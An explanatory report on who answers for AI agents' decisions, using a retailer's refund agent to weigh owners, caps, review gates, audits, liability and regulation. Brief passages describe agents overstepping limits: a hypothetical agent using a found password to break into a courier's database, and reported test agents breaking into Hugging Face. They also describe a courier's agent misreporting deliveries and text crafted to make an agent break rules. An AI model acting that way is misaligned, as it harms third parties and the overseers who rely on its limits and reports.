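# Accountability for decisions delegated to AI agents: the proposed arrangements and the evidence that they work

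## What accountability for an AI agent's decisions means and how its effect is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three parts: a language model that makes the decisions, tools that let it read and change other computer systems, and written instructions that set its limits. Organisations use agents to answer customers, change software, screen job applicants and pay out money. When an agent makes a wrong decision, a person or firm has to answer for it, and regulators, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to decide who. Whether any of these arrangements makes wrong decisions less common is a separate and harder question.

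OpenAI's guide gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent because it involves judgement and exceptions. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services has just added agents that process refunds to its customer-service software. For example, a retailer's agent might decide 10,000 refund claims, each time reading the customer's message, looking up the order, comparing the case with the returns policy, and paying or refusing. It can pay a claim that the policy excludes, which costs the retailer money, or refuse a claim that the customer is entitled to, which costs the customer money and may break consumer law.

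The retailer has delegated these decisions by giving the agent authority to act on its behalf within stated limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation is more than splitting up work, because it assigns authority and responsibility and so involves accountability for outcomes. They also list features of a task that affect how much supervision it needs, including whether anyone can undo the result and how hard it is to check. Some refund decisions are easier to undo or check than others. The retailer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused, if the customer complains, but it loses most of the money it sends to a fraudster. A clerk can check in seconds whether a parcel came back within 30 days, but it is harder to check whether the jacket was already torn when it reached the customer.

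### Accountability as a relation

A much-used definition comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between two parties, which he called the actor and the forum. The actor must explain and defend what he or she has done, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a concept narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency of the European Union was accountable.

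In the refund case, the actor might be the retailer's head of customer service, and the forum a finance director who reviews a sample of decisions every month. For a breach of consumer law, the actor is the retailer itself and the forum is a regulator or a court. Bovens's actor is always a person or an organisation, so it cannot be the AI agent. The agent can generate an explanation of why it refused a claim, and the retailer can switch it off, but switching it off only repairs the process, and no person or organisation has yet answered for the refusal.

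Bovens insisted on the last element, consequences, against writers who thought reporting and debate were enough. In his view, the possibility of a penalty distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information, even if the forum never imposes one. He deliberately kept the term "consequences" broad, so that it covers fines, dismissal, a veto, bad publicity, or a critical report from an ombudsman who has no power to punish.

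So far, accountability has meant a mechanism. People also call an organisation accountable to praise it for behaving openly and fairly. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* treats this as a different concept, accountability as a virtue. A firm that describes its AI as accountable may mean only the virtue. The mechanism is easier to test for, since one can ask who reports to whom and what happens if the account is poor.

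### Responsibility, liability, transparency and oversight

Responsibility is the broadest of the related terms. It can mean having caused something, deserving blame for it, or having a duty to see that it goes well. Someone can be responsible in any of these senses without having to explain themselves to anyone.

Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, states that businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. However, a firm can pay compensation for years without anyone there having to explain why its agent keeps refusing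 valid refund claims.

Bovens calls transparency only a prerequisite of accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. If the retailer puts its refund statistics on a website but no one has the job of questioning them, it is transparent but not accountable. He also distinguishes accountability from control. A hard cap of £200 on what the agent may pay directs conduct in advance, but it does not require anyone to give an account. Consultation and participation are not forms of accountability either, because they feed into a decision beforehand and lack justification, judgement and consequences. Deliberating before a decision therefore does not by itself make a group accountable.

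Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system with the power to correct or stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for oversight to reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power (a working way to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see when and how to intervene), self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that simply adding a person does not guarantee better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability. One job can include both oversight and accountability. A clerk who reviews an AI agent's refunds oversees the agent, but she is accountable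 only if she must justify her reviewing to someone.

### Blame that lands nowhere, or on the wrong person

The philosophical debate began with the worry that there may be nobody to hold responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can no longer predict. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

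Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished four gaps. There may be no one whom others can fairly blame; people may be unable to explain to each other decisions that an opaque system shaped; citizens may get no explanation from public agencies; and those who build or use AI may lack the awareness or motivation to prevent harm. They also denied that learning machines created the first gap. Large organisations have always had it, and Bovens discusses it as "the problem of many hands". For example, a refund might be wrongly refused because of a model built by one company, a returns policy drafted by the retailer's lawyers, and a delivery record that a courier entered late, leaving each contributor with a decent excuse.

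Bovens describes four ways a forum can handle the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation liable as a single body, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He thinks the last is the fairest, but it is also the hardest to apply when there is a long chain of contributors. The CMA takes the first approach, which avoids the search for a culprit.

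*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves an impossibility theorem about groups of people and AI agents. In its model, once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold and people and agents influence each other in a loop, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individual members can meet four conditions together: nobody bears responsibility without having contributed causally, nobody bears more than they could have foreseen, at least one member bears a non-trivial share, and the shares add up to the whole. The theorem applies only to schemes that must meet all four. Consumer law as the CMA describes it drops the second, because the retailer's responsibility does not depend on whether anybody there foresaw the particular refusal. A retailer's refund agent also has an obvious responsible entity behind it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a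 harder case, in which agents operate at scale with no such entity.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more the people around a system can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to prevent its mistakes. For the question of errors, this is the most useful claim in the literature. It is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence can count for or against it.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title phrase for cases in which someone with little control over an automated system is blamed for its failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in these cases the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

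One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation, took over but failed to recover from a stall. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

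Elish does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the software and its manufacturer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Her cases concern perceived blame, mostly in the American press, not legal liability. They establish that the pattern exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

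The same thing could easily happen at a refund desk. Suppose the 10,000 claims arrive in one week and a single clerk must confirm each decision. In a 40-hour week, she has 14.4 seconds per claim. Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the components of moral responsibility. The clerk has causal power because she can reject a decision, but in 14.4 seconds she can hardly have epistemic access to a dispute about a torn jacket. By that standard, she is not responsible for most of the errors she misses. Yet she might well have to explain herself to a manager and lose her job. This would satisfy every element of Bovens's definition, but the agent would go on making the same mistakes.

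### What counts as an effect

The effect of an arrangement is the change it makes in errors or harms, compared with what would have happened without it. If wrong refunds fall after the retailer appoints an owner for the agent in January, the cause may instead be that January claims were easier than the Christmas ones, or that the supplier released a better model that month.

Three other results are often used as substitutes for this one. Compliance means that the arrangement exists, with a named owner and a log that contains entries. Perceived legitimacy means that customers or staff accept the decisions more readily. The ability to assign blame means that, after a failure, someone can find out who approved what. All three are worth having, but they can improve while the number of wrong refunds stays the same. Bovens similarly distinguished learning, in which officials get better at their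 work because they must account for it, from indirect benefits such as legitimacy and public catharsis after a disaster. In 2007 he wrote that systematic research on the effects of accountability was very scarce.

To count errors, the retailer needs to know the correct decision on each claim it checks. It cannot rely on complaints, because customers who receive money by mistake rarely write in, so it would need someone to take the time to decide a sample of claims again. It would also need to weight errors by seriousness, because a simple count treats a £5 overpayment and a refused £900 claim as equal.

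### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A human reviewer looks at all of them. Her catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that she corrects, and her wrong override rate is the share of correct decisions that she changes for the worse.

With a catch rate of 60%, she corrects 120 errors and leaves 80. With a wrong override rate of 1%, she also spoils 98 of the 9,800 decisions that were right. The total after review is 80 + 98 = 178 errors, 22 fewer than without review. A retailer that counted only her corrections would credit her with 120. If her wrong override rate is 2%, she spoils 196 decisions and the total is 276, so the retailer would have had fewer errors without her review.

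In general, let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the agent's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong override rate. The number of wrong decisions after review is

$$N\,[\,e(1-c) + (1-e)\,w\,]$$

Without review it is *Ne*. Review therefore helps only when the errors it removes outnumber those it adds, that is, when *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, or

$$w < c\,\frac{e}{1-e}$$

At a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate the break-even point is a wrong override rate of about 1.22%. Even a reviewer who caught every error would do net harm above 2.04%. The condition also tightens as the agent improves, because there is less to catch and more to spoil:

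| Agent's error rate | Highest wrong override rate at which a 60% catch rate still helps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.67% |
| 5% | 3.16% |
| 2% | 1.22% |
| 1% | 0.61% |
| 0.5% | 0.30% |

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so the retailer has to weight them if they are not. With the 2% override rate, review still saves money, before counting the reviewer's wages, if an average corrected error would have cost more than 1.63 times as much as an average spoiled decision (196 divided by 120).

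One remedy is to send the reviewer only the suspicious claims, where errors are more common. CBS News' *Retailers fight return fraud with artificial intelligence* reports that Happy Returns, a company that handles returns for clothing brands, flags about 1% of the returns dropped off with it as high risk and confirms fraud in roughly 13.5% of those. Out of 10,000 returns, that would be 100 flags and 13 or 14 confirmed frauds, so refusing every flagged return would mostly affect customers with no confirmed fraud against them. Review can still help. If the agent would otherwise pay every flagged claim, a reviewer who catches 60% of the fraud reduces total errors as long as she wrongly refuses fewer than about 9.4% of the legitimate claims. But she would see only the flagged returns. Happy Returns also estimates that as many as one return in nine is fraudulent, and if that is roughly right for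 the same pool of returns, nearly all of the fraud is in returns that were never flagged.

An accountability arrangement can change any of the three rates. An owner who answers for results may rewrite the agent's instructions and lower *e*; reducing it from 2% to 1.78% would do as much good as the first reviewer did. A reviewer who must justify her decisions may check more carefully and raise *c*, but she may also start refusing doubtful claims to protect herself, which raises *w*. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, mostly concern *c*, and a study that reports only *c* cannot show whether review helped.

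### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show the direction of an incentive's effect, given its assumptions, but not the size of that effect in an actual firm. Experiments are the best evidence of cause, since the researcher sets the comparison and usually knows the right answers, but they use short tasks and often volunteers with little at stake. Usage data from working agents record what people do, such as how often they approve an agent's actions or interrupt it, but seldom whether the decision was correct. Surveys show which safeguards organisations report having and whether managers believe in them. Audits, inquiries and court cases can trace one failure in detail and prove that a safeguard did not work on that occasion. But investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so their reports give no failure rate and leave out the errors that a safeguard stopped.

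## Arrangements that make named people and firms answer for AI agents

Most proposals for governing AI agents combine a named owner, limits on what the agent can do, approval by a person, records, a way to stop the agent, audits, and legal liability, with or without insurance. Owners and reviewers can reduce the number of errors, while a spending cap has little effect on that number but limits what the errors cost.

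### Owners and limits

The named owner of the refund agent might be the head of customer service, who approves its instructions and answers to the finance director for its results. If her appraisal takes wrong refunds into account, she has a reason to look for them and the authority to fix their cause. This should help most with repeated errors, such as when a badly worded instruction makes the agent misread the returns policy hundreds of times. The arrangement takes some of a senior person's time. A firm can also easily fake it by putting someone's name in a register without giving them the power to change the instructions or switch the agent off.

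An owner also has to know which rules the agent is following. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when a firm's decision rules move out of its governed software and into an agent's instructions. Suppose someone adds a line in November telling the refund agent to be generous with loyal customers. By spring, nobody may remember who wrote it, whether anyone tested it, or whether it agrees with the published policy. The retailer still answers for every decision that follows from the line. The paper illustrates its seven propositions with cases such as procurement and legal services, but it does not measure whether giving rules an owner reduces errors.

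Limits on an agent's authority work best when the systems it connects to enforce them. An instruction never to pay more than £200 works only if the model follows it every time, even when a customer's message contains text designed to make it break the rule. If the payment system rejects any request from the agent above £200, the limit holds whatever the model does, and nobody has to watch for breaches.

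A limit on each payment needs to be combined with a cumulative cap. Without one, 2,000 false claims of £190 each in a single day would all pass under the limit and cost £380,000. A cumulative cap of £60,000 a day would stop the payments after at most 315 of those claims. The payment system has to keep the running total, because several copies of the agent may be working at once and each could otherwise spend the same remaining allowance. A second cumulative cap, on what one customer can receive over 90 days, would slow a fraudster who submits many small claims.

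Besides requiring engineering work, caps block honest claims in the busy weeks after Christmas, so the system should queue those claims for staff. If the agent refuses them instead, the cap replaces overpayments with wrongful refusals. No cap on payments protects a customer whose valid claim the agent turns down.

### Approval, escalation and suspension

At an approval gate, the agent waits until a person accepts or rejects the action. This reviewer answers to the owner for her checks. If 5% of the retailer's 10,000 weekly claims are for more than £200, and a clerk needs five minutes for each, checking them takes about 42 hours a week, which is roughly one full-time job and far more realistic than having one clerk check all 10,000.

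At a 2% error rate, those 500 claims contain 10 errors. A clerk who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions fixes six errors and introduces about five, so her review removes only about one error overall. The gate is therefore worthwhile only if the claims are large, if she catches more errors now that she has five minutes, or if the claims she reviews are selected because they are more likely to be wrong.

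Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a plan, built around approval gates, for increasing an agent's freedom in stages. At first the agent only recommends and people decide. Next, people and agents share the work. The agent then carries out narrow tasks under review, and finally acts more independently within set policies. The plan calls for firms to move an agent up only when its record justifies it, and to keep logs and the power to intervene at every stage.

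Cheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers customers' emails. Its log shows that the policy required approval "after email is generated", and that a language model judged from the progress records whether that condition had been met. The model judged correctly in this case, but such an approval gate can fail before any human sees the case if a model wrongly decides that no approval is due. For refunds above a fixed sum, a numerical rule in the payment system would avoid the problem. Cheng and colleagues combine fixed rules with model judgement, and they present the example as an illustration, not an empirical evaluation.

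Escalation sends a case to a person because the agent lacks the authority or the information to decide it. It is meant to reduce errors on unusual cases, such as the torn jacket. If the agent escalates only when its confidence is low, escalation won't catch the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The retailer can add triggers that do not depend on the agent's confidence, such as a fraud flag or a delivery record that contradicts the customer's account. Each extra trigger takes staff time and makes some customers wait.

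Suspension matters most for errors that repeat. At a 2% error rate, the agent makes about 29 wrong decisions a day. Stopping it after two days instead of 30 would prevent about 800 of them, provided that whoever takes over does not make the same mistakes. Claims would still arrive while the agent is off. At five minutes each, a day's claims need about 119 hours of work, or 15 clerks on eight-hour shifts. A supervisor with no spare staff will hesitate to stop the agent, so suspension also requires another way to handle claims.

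### Records and audits

An audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct a decision and find out who authorised it. It does not prevent errors by itself, but it can reduce later ones if someone reads it, finds the cause of an error and has the power to fix it. It may also make staff more careful if they expect someone to read it.

Ordinary logs often record too little for an outsider to judge whether a firm's decision process was adequate. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes the evidence needed for that judgment from evidence that the firm followed its process. In the paper's example, a fraud system gives a transaction a score of 0.72. Only transactions scoring 0.75 or above go to a human reviewer, so this one passes without review, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator cannot learn from the case if the log contains only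 "approved", because they need to know the score, the threshold, the rules the system applied and the reasons for setting the threshold there.

His own schema for such records has six parts, including the decision's context, its logic, and any human override. He assessed how well four types of system could fill in these parts. Systems that follow fixed rules could fill in five by design, while agentic systems could fully fill in none. He gives three reasons for the agentic systems' result: a decision may emerge from many steps without being made at any single point, the evidence may be scattered across several companies' systems, and it may be unclear who was responsible for which step.

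This was an analytical scoring exercise, not a count of failures in working systems. It also describes chains of agents better than a lone refund agent, whose request to the payment system is a fairly clear decision point. Solozobov concedes that records alone cannot show whether a human override was a real review or a formality. Detailed records also create a burden, because the retailer must store and protect the customer messages and purchases they contain.

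An internal auditor answers to the board or its audit committee and should not report to the agent's owner. Her best way to measure error rates is to take a random sample of closed claims and decide them again. A precise estimate needs a large sample. If she checks 300 claims and finds six errors, her estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. To estimate it to within half a percentage point, she needs about 3,000 claims, which take 250 hours at five minutes each. A smaller sample can still reveal a glaring fault.

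External auditors are more independent than internal auditors, but they cost more, know the business less well, and depend on the firm for access. A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, so a regulator or similar body needs to read the audit report and have the power to act on it.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm answer to the people it harms, and to regulators and courts. In theory, it reduces errors because firms that must pay for them have a reason to spend money on preventing them. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) calls this the stick. The carrot is immunity from liability for companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. Immunity may bring more openness, but it removes the financial reason to prevent harm, so the audits would have to be good.

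Supporters of liability disagree about whether companies should pay for any harm that their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. They also disagree about how to divide the cost among the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, make the cost even harder to divide.

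American law already prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its software acted on its own. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the standard restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, likewise bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

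Insurance spreads the cost of rare, large losses. It also gives the insurer a financial stake in how the firm behaves, so the insurer can demand caps or audits as a condition of cover and charge more to firms with bad records. If the premium does not depend on the firm's behavior, insurance weakens the firm's incentive to prevent errors, because it has less to lose from them. For the refund agent, ordinary overpayments are too small and too regular to be worth insuring. Insurance makes more sense for a fault that wrongly refuses thousands of customers or exposes their data.

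### The arrangements applied to the refund agent

The sums below are illustrative. They assume that the retailer normally pays about £50,000 a day in refunds.

| Arrangement | Setting | Who acts and who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Approves instructions and limits; can suspend the agent | Head of customer service, to the finance director |
| Limit per claim | £200 | The payment system rejects larger requests; the payments manager answers to the finance director for the setting |
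| Cumulative caps | £400 per customer in 90 days; £60,000 a day in total | The payment system queues further claims; the owner must explain any increase to the finance director |
| Approval gate | Any payment or refusal on a claim above £200 | A trained clerk decides and answers to the owner |
| Audit trail | Claim, evidence used, version of policy and model, decision, any override | The IT manager keeps it and answers to the internal auditor |
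| Escalation and suspension | Fraud flags and conflicting records go to staff; a supervisor can stop all payments | The shift supervisor, to the owner |
| Audit | 3,000 random closed claims decided again each quarter | The internal auditor, to the audit committee |
| Liability | Compensation for wrongful refusals | The retailer, to customers, regulators and courts |

The payments manager controls the caps because the person who spends under them should not also set them. The approval gate covers refusals as well as payments, because a gate on payments alone would protect the retailer's money much better than its customers'.

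### What governments ask for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and equip users to act responsibly. It recommends narrow access to tools and data, and human approval before high-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to audit whether their human oversight is working. The advice on audits is the most relevant to error rates, but it leaves each organisation to produce its own evidence.

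The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of the same ideas into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they believe it presents a serious risk. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

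These duties would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the refund agent, because the Act does not list refunds as a high-risk use. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Some transparency rules are in force in December 2026. Axios reported in August that regulators can now fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content properly. The retailer's customers should therefore learn that they are writing to an AI, but the Act gives them no right to have a person check the agent's refusal.

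In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It is still a bill, and it covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the federal law against computer hacking to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

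The bill addresses a gap in existing hacking law, which generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, as Dickinson Wright explain. That is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill would not cover a wrongly refused refund. It might cover the retailer if its agent, unable to find a delivery record, used a password it had come across to get into the courier's database and damaged it, but only if the conditions of knowledge and recklessness were met.

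Hawley had argued for more than this at a Senate hearing the day before. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he wanted AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. A test of "reasonable safeguards" is closer to liability for carelessness than to liability for all harm. The hearing dealt partly with an attack in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and models. Hawley's evidence that the law would work was a prediction, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that developers who expected to be liable would pay more attention to how they train their models. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

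The bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the full title of Warner's bill as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act.

The White House and the AI industry have preferred voluntary safety commitments. According to Krishnan, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable because a company could stop being morally bound. Under Bovens's broad definition of accountability, bad publicity for a company that broke the pledge would still count as a consequence, if the public learned of the breach.

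### Contracts that pass responsibility to the customer

The retailer will probably buy its agent, or the model behind it, from another company, and their contract determines who bears the final cost of a mistake. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the customer responsible for the actions that agentic features take on its behalf, including payments. The customer must also set clear instructions and limits, review the agent's actions and provide oversight that suits the task. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses makes the customer "solely responsible" for its use of outputs and for checking their accuracy. OpenAI does promise to cover some legal claims against its business customers, but those described in the service terms concern intellectual property, not mistaken payments by agents.

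Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that suppliers typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, unless the customer negotiates hard. Under these terms, the business that deployed an agent usually bears the loss if the agent wrongly authorises a payment.

These clauses do not weaken the rights of the retailer's own customers. Under the CMA's guidance, the retailer is responsible to them no matter who built the agent, and the contract only determines whether it can recover the money from its supplier. In the United States, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 states, lets customers reverse certain erroneous transactions made through an agent that gave them no chance to correct the error, and providers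 cannot remove that right by contract.

A reasonable case for holding the deployer responsible is that the retailer writes the returns policy, sets the caps and decides how many clerks to employ, while the model's supplier controls none of this. But the retailer cannot retrain the model or inspect how it works, and a supplier that bears none of the cost of the model's errors has less reason to reduce them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's argument about people who can legitimately avoid blame also applies to companies. Competition gives suppliers some reason to reduce errors, because customers can leave a supplier whose agents keep making mistakes, but this works only if customers can measure the mistakes.

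Providers can also use contracts to demand safeguards. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's updated usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, requires high-risk uses, such as health, legal and financial cases, to have a person with the authority to review and change the model's recommendations. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) notes that the policy also applies when a business reaches the models through a cloud provider or a reseller. The policy therefore adds an approval gate by private agreement, and the deployer answers to its supplier. The requirement concerns the reviewer's authority, so a reviewer who meets it could still have only 14.4 seconds per case.

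### When agents deal with other organisations' agents

All the arrangements in the table assume that the retailer controls the agent and the systems around it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when this assumption fails. They sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share.

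Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The retailer's refund agent might pass claims to a second agent that checks for fraud, and the retailer could inspect or stop either. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared setting with agreed rules. In a marketplace that a third company runs, the refund agent might ask a courier's agent whether a parcel arrived. Open environments have no central authority. Customers might send their own AI agents to file claims, and the retailer might not know what those agents are or who runs them.

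The deployer has less control at each successive tier. In the federated case, the owner can suspend her own agent but not the courier's. Her audit trail shows that the courier's agent replied "delivered", but the reasons for that reply are in the courier's records. Reid and colleagues also expect new failures from misaligned incentives. For example, if the courier has to pay for lost parcels, its agent may report doubtful deliveries as successful, and the retailer's agent will then refuse valid claims even though it is working as its owner intended. The shared rules have to require firms to keep and exchange evidence, set out a procedure for disputes, and give someone the power to exclude a firm that breaks them.

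The daily cap on refunds works in every tier because it limits the retailer's own payments, whoever requests them. The cap per customer is weaker in an open environment, where one person may be able to run many agents under different names. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the missing infrastructure that controls depend on.

Hydari and Muzaffar's theory can help a firm decide which tasks to hand to outsiders, based on how hard the output is to check and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else. The result of a tracking number lookup is easy to check, and a contract can make the courier pay for false data, so the retailer can safely buy that service. Whether the jacket was torn before delivery is hard to check, and the retailer answers for the refusal whatever its supplier promised. The retailer should therefore keep the evidence and the final decision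 on such claims, even if outside agents do some of the work.

Reid and colleagues intend their report to inform decisions about which controls to apply and whether to deploy an agent at all. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how multi-agent systems fail, and say that researchers still have to develop methods for evaluating such systems. They also warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last.

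### New management methods or old ones firmly applied

Companies already control people who spend company money by setting spending limits, separating the person who approves a payment from the one who requests it, and checking samples afterwards. The CMA treats an agent's conduct much as it treats an employee's, and almost everything in the table for the refund agent would have been familiar to an accountant in 1990. Firms can also fix rule debt by conventional means, giving each instruction an owner, a version number and a test, as they do for other software.

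Those who want new methods argue that the old ones rely on a slower and more orderly process. Solozobov argues that existing frameworks were written for systems in which someone can identify the point of decision and the person who made it. Cheng and colleagues accept general standards such as those of NIST, the American standards agency, but find that they lack instructions for controlling an agent while it is running. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told the Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Krishnan reports that Painter asked for more public information about how well safeguards work.

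The case for conventional controls is stronger when one firm controls the agent and the agent acts through a few well-defined systems. A retailer that lacks a daily cap and a random audit should introduce those before it buys more elaborate controls. Agents do make decisions in greater volume, but banks and card companies have long used automatic limits and alarms for millions of transactions. The case for new methods is stronger for long chains of agents and for dealings between firms, where an owner may be unable to find a decision, let alone reverse it.

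The retailer could test part of this dispute by assigning claims at random to two copies of the same agent. Both would have ordinary refund controls, and one would also have detailed decision records and staged autonomy. Clerks who do not know which copy handled a claim would then decide a sample again. Solozobov expects one of his propositions, on how failures in one layer of governance spread to others, to be testable in working systems. His paper supplies the analysis for such a test but no result, and Cheng and colleagues likewise offer a design without measuring its effect on errors.

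## How deliberative and consensus-based governance differs

Deliberative governance gives a decision to a group whose members exchange reasons before they decide. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if every member agrees or, in a weaker version, if none objects. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other. Shareholders voting by post can require unanimity without discussing the proposal, and a manager can discuss a proposal with her staff and then decide alone.

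Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms. Two of these boards approved algorithms by consensus, one by unanimous vote and one by majority. Another left the decision to its co-chairs, and three had no power to decide.

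### The main forms

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a standard case goes to five members, at least one from the region the post mainly affects. They read a statement from the user, Meta's reasons and any outside expertise they requested, then deliberate in private. Every panellist must vote. The written decision gives the panel's reasons, along with any dissenting views if the members cannot reach consensus. The full board comments on the draft and can, by majority, send the case to a new panel. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the result.

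Hadley and colleagues describe company boards that review whole algorithms. Such a board might approve the retailer's refund agent without ever seeing a refund claim.

Sociocracy is a way of running an organisation through small groups, called circles, that decide by consent. In the process described by Sociocracy For All, which promotes the method, someone presents a proposal, members ask questions until they understand it, each gives a brief reaction, and each then says whether he or she objects. Members need not like the proposal, but they should object if they have reason to think it would harm the circle's aim. For example, a worker at a bakery that exists to bake healthy bread could object to selling frozen products. Permateachers' *What is the Sociocratic Circle-organization Method?* distinguishes an objection from a veto, which a member may use without giving an argument. The method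 has had some use in practice. *Construction Principles and Design Rules in the Case of Circular Design* (Romme and Endenburg, 2006) drew on tests of a circular design process in over 30 organisations.

In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote on proposals through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member controls, and software can carry out the result automatically. Members' voting power usually depends on how many of the organisation's tokens they hold. They may debate a proposal in an online forum first, but the vote is valid without debate. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a related system in which AI agents with different owners deliberate and vote on the rules for their joint work. Software enforces the rules, and an agent's human owner bears the penalties for its conduct. The agents cannot change the basic rules, such as how the system updates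 their reputations.

A panel gives affected people a say. The retailer could invite 12 recent customers to question its staff and recommend changes to the returns policy, drawing them at random so that it cannot pick friendly ones. The Oversight Board gives users less of a say, since they can submit a statement but have no vote.

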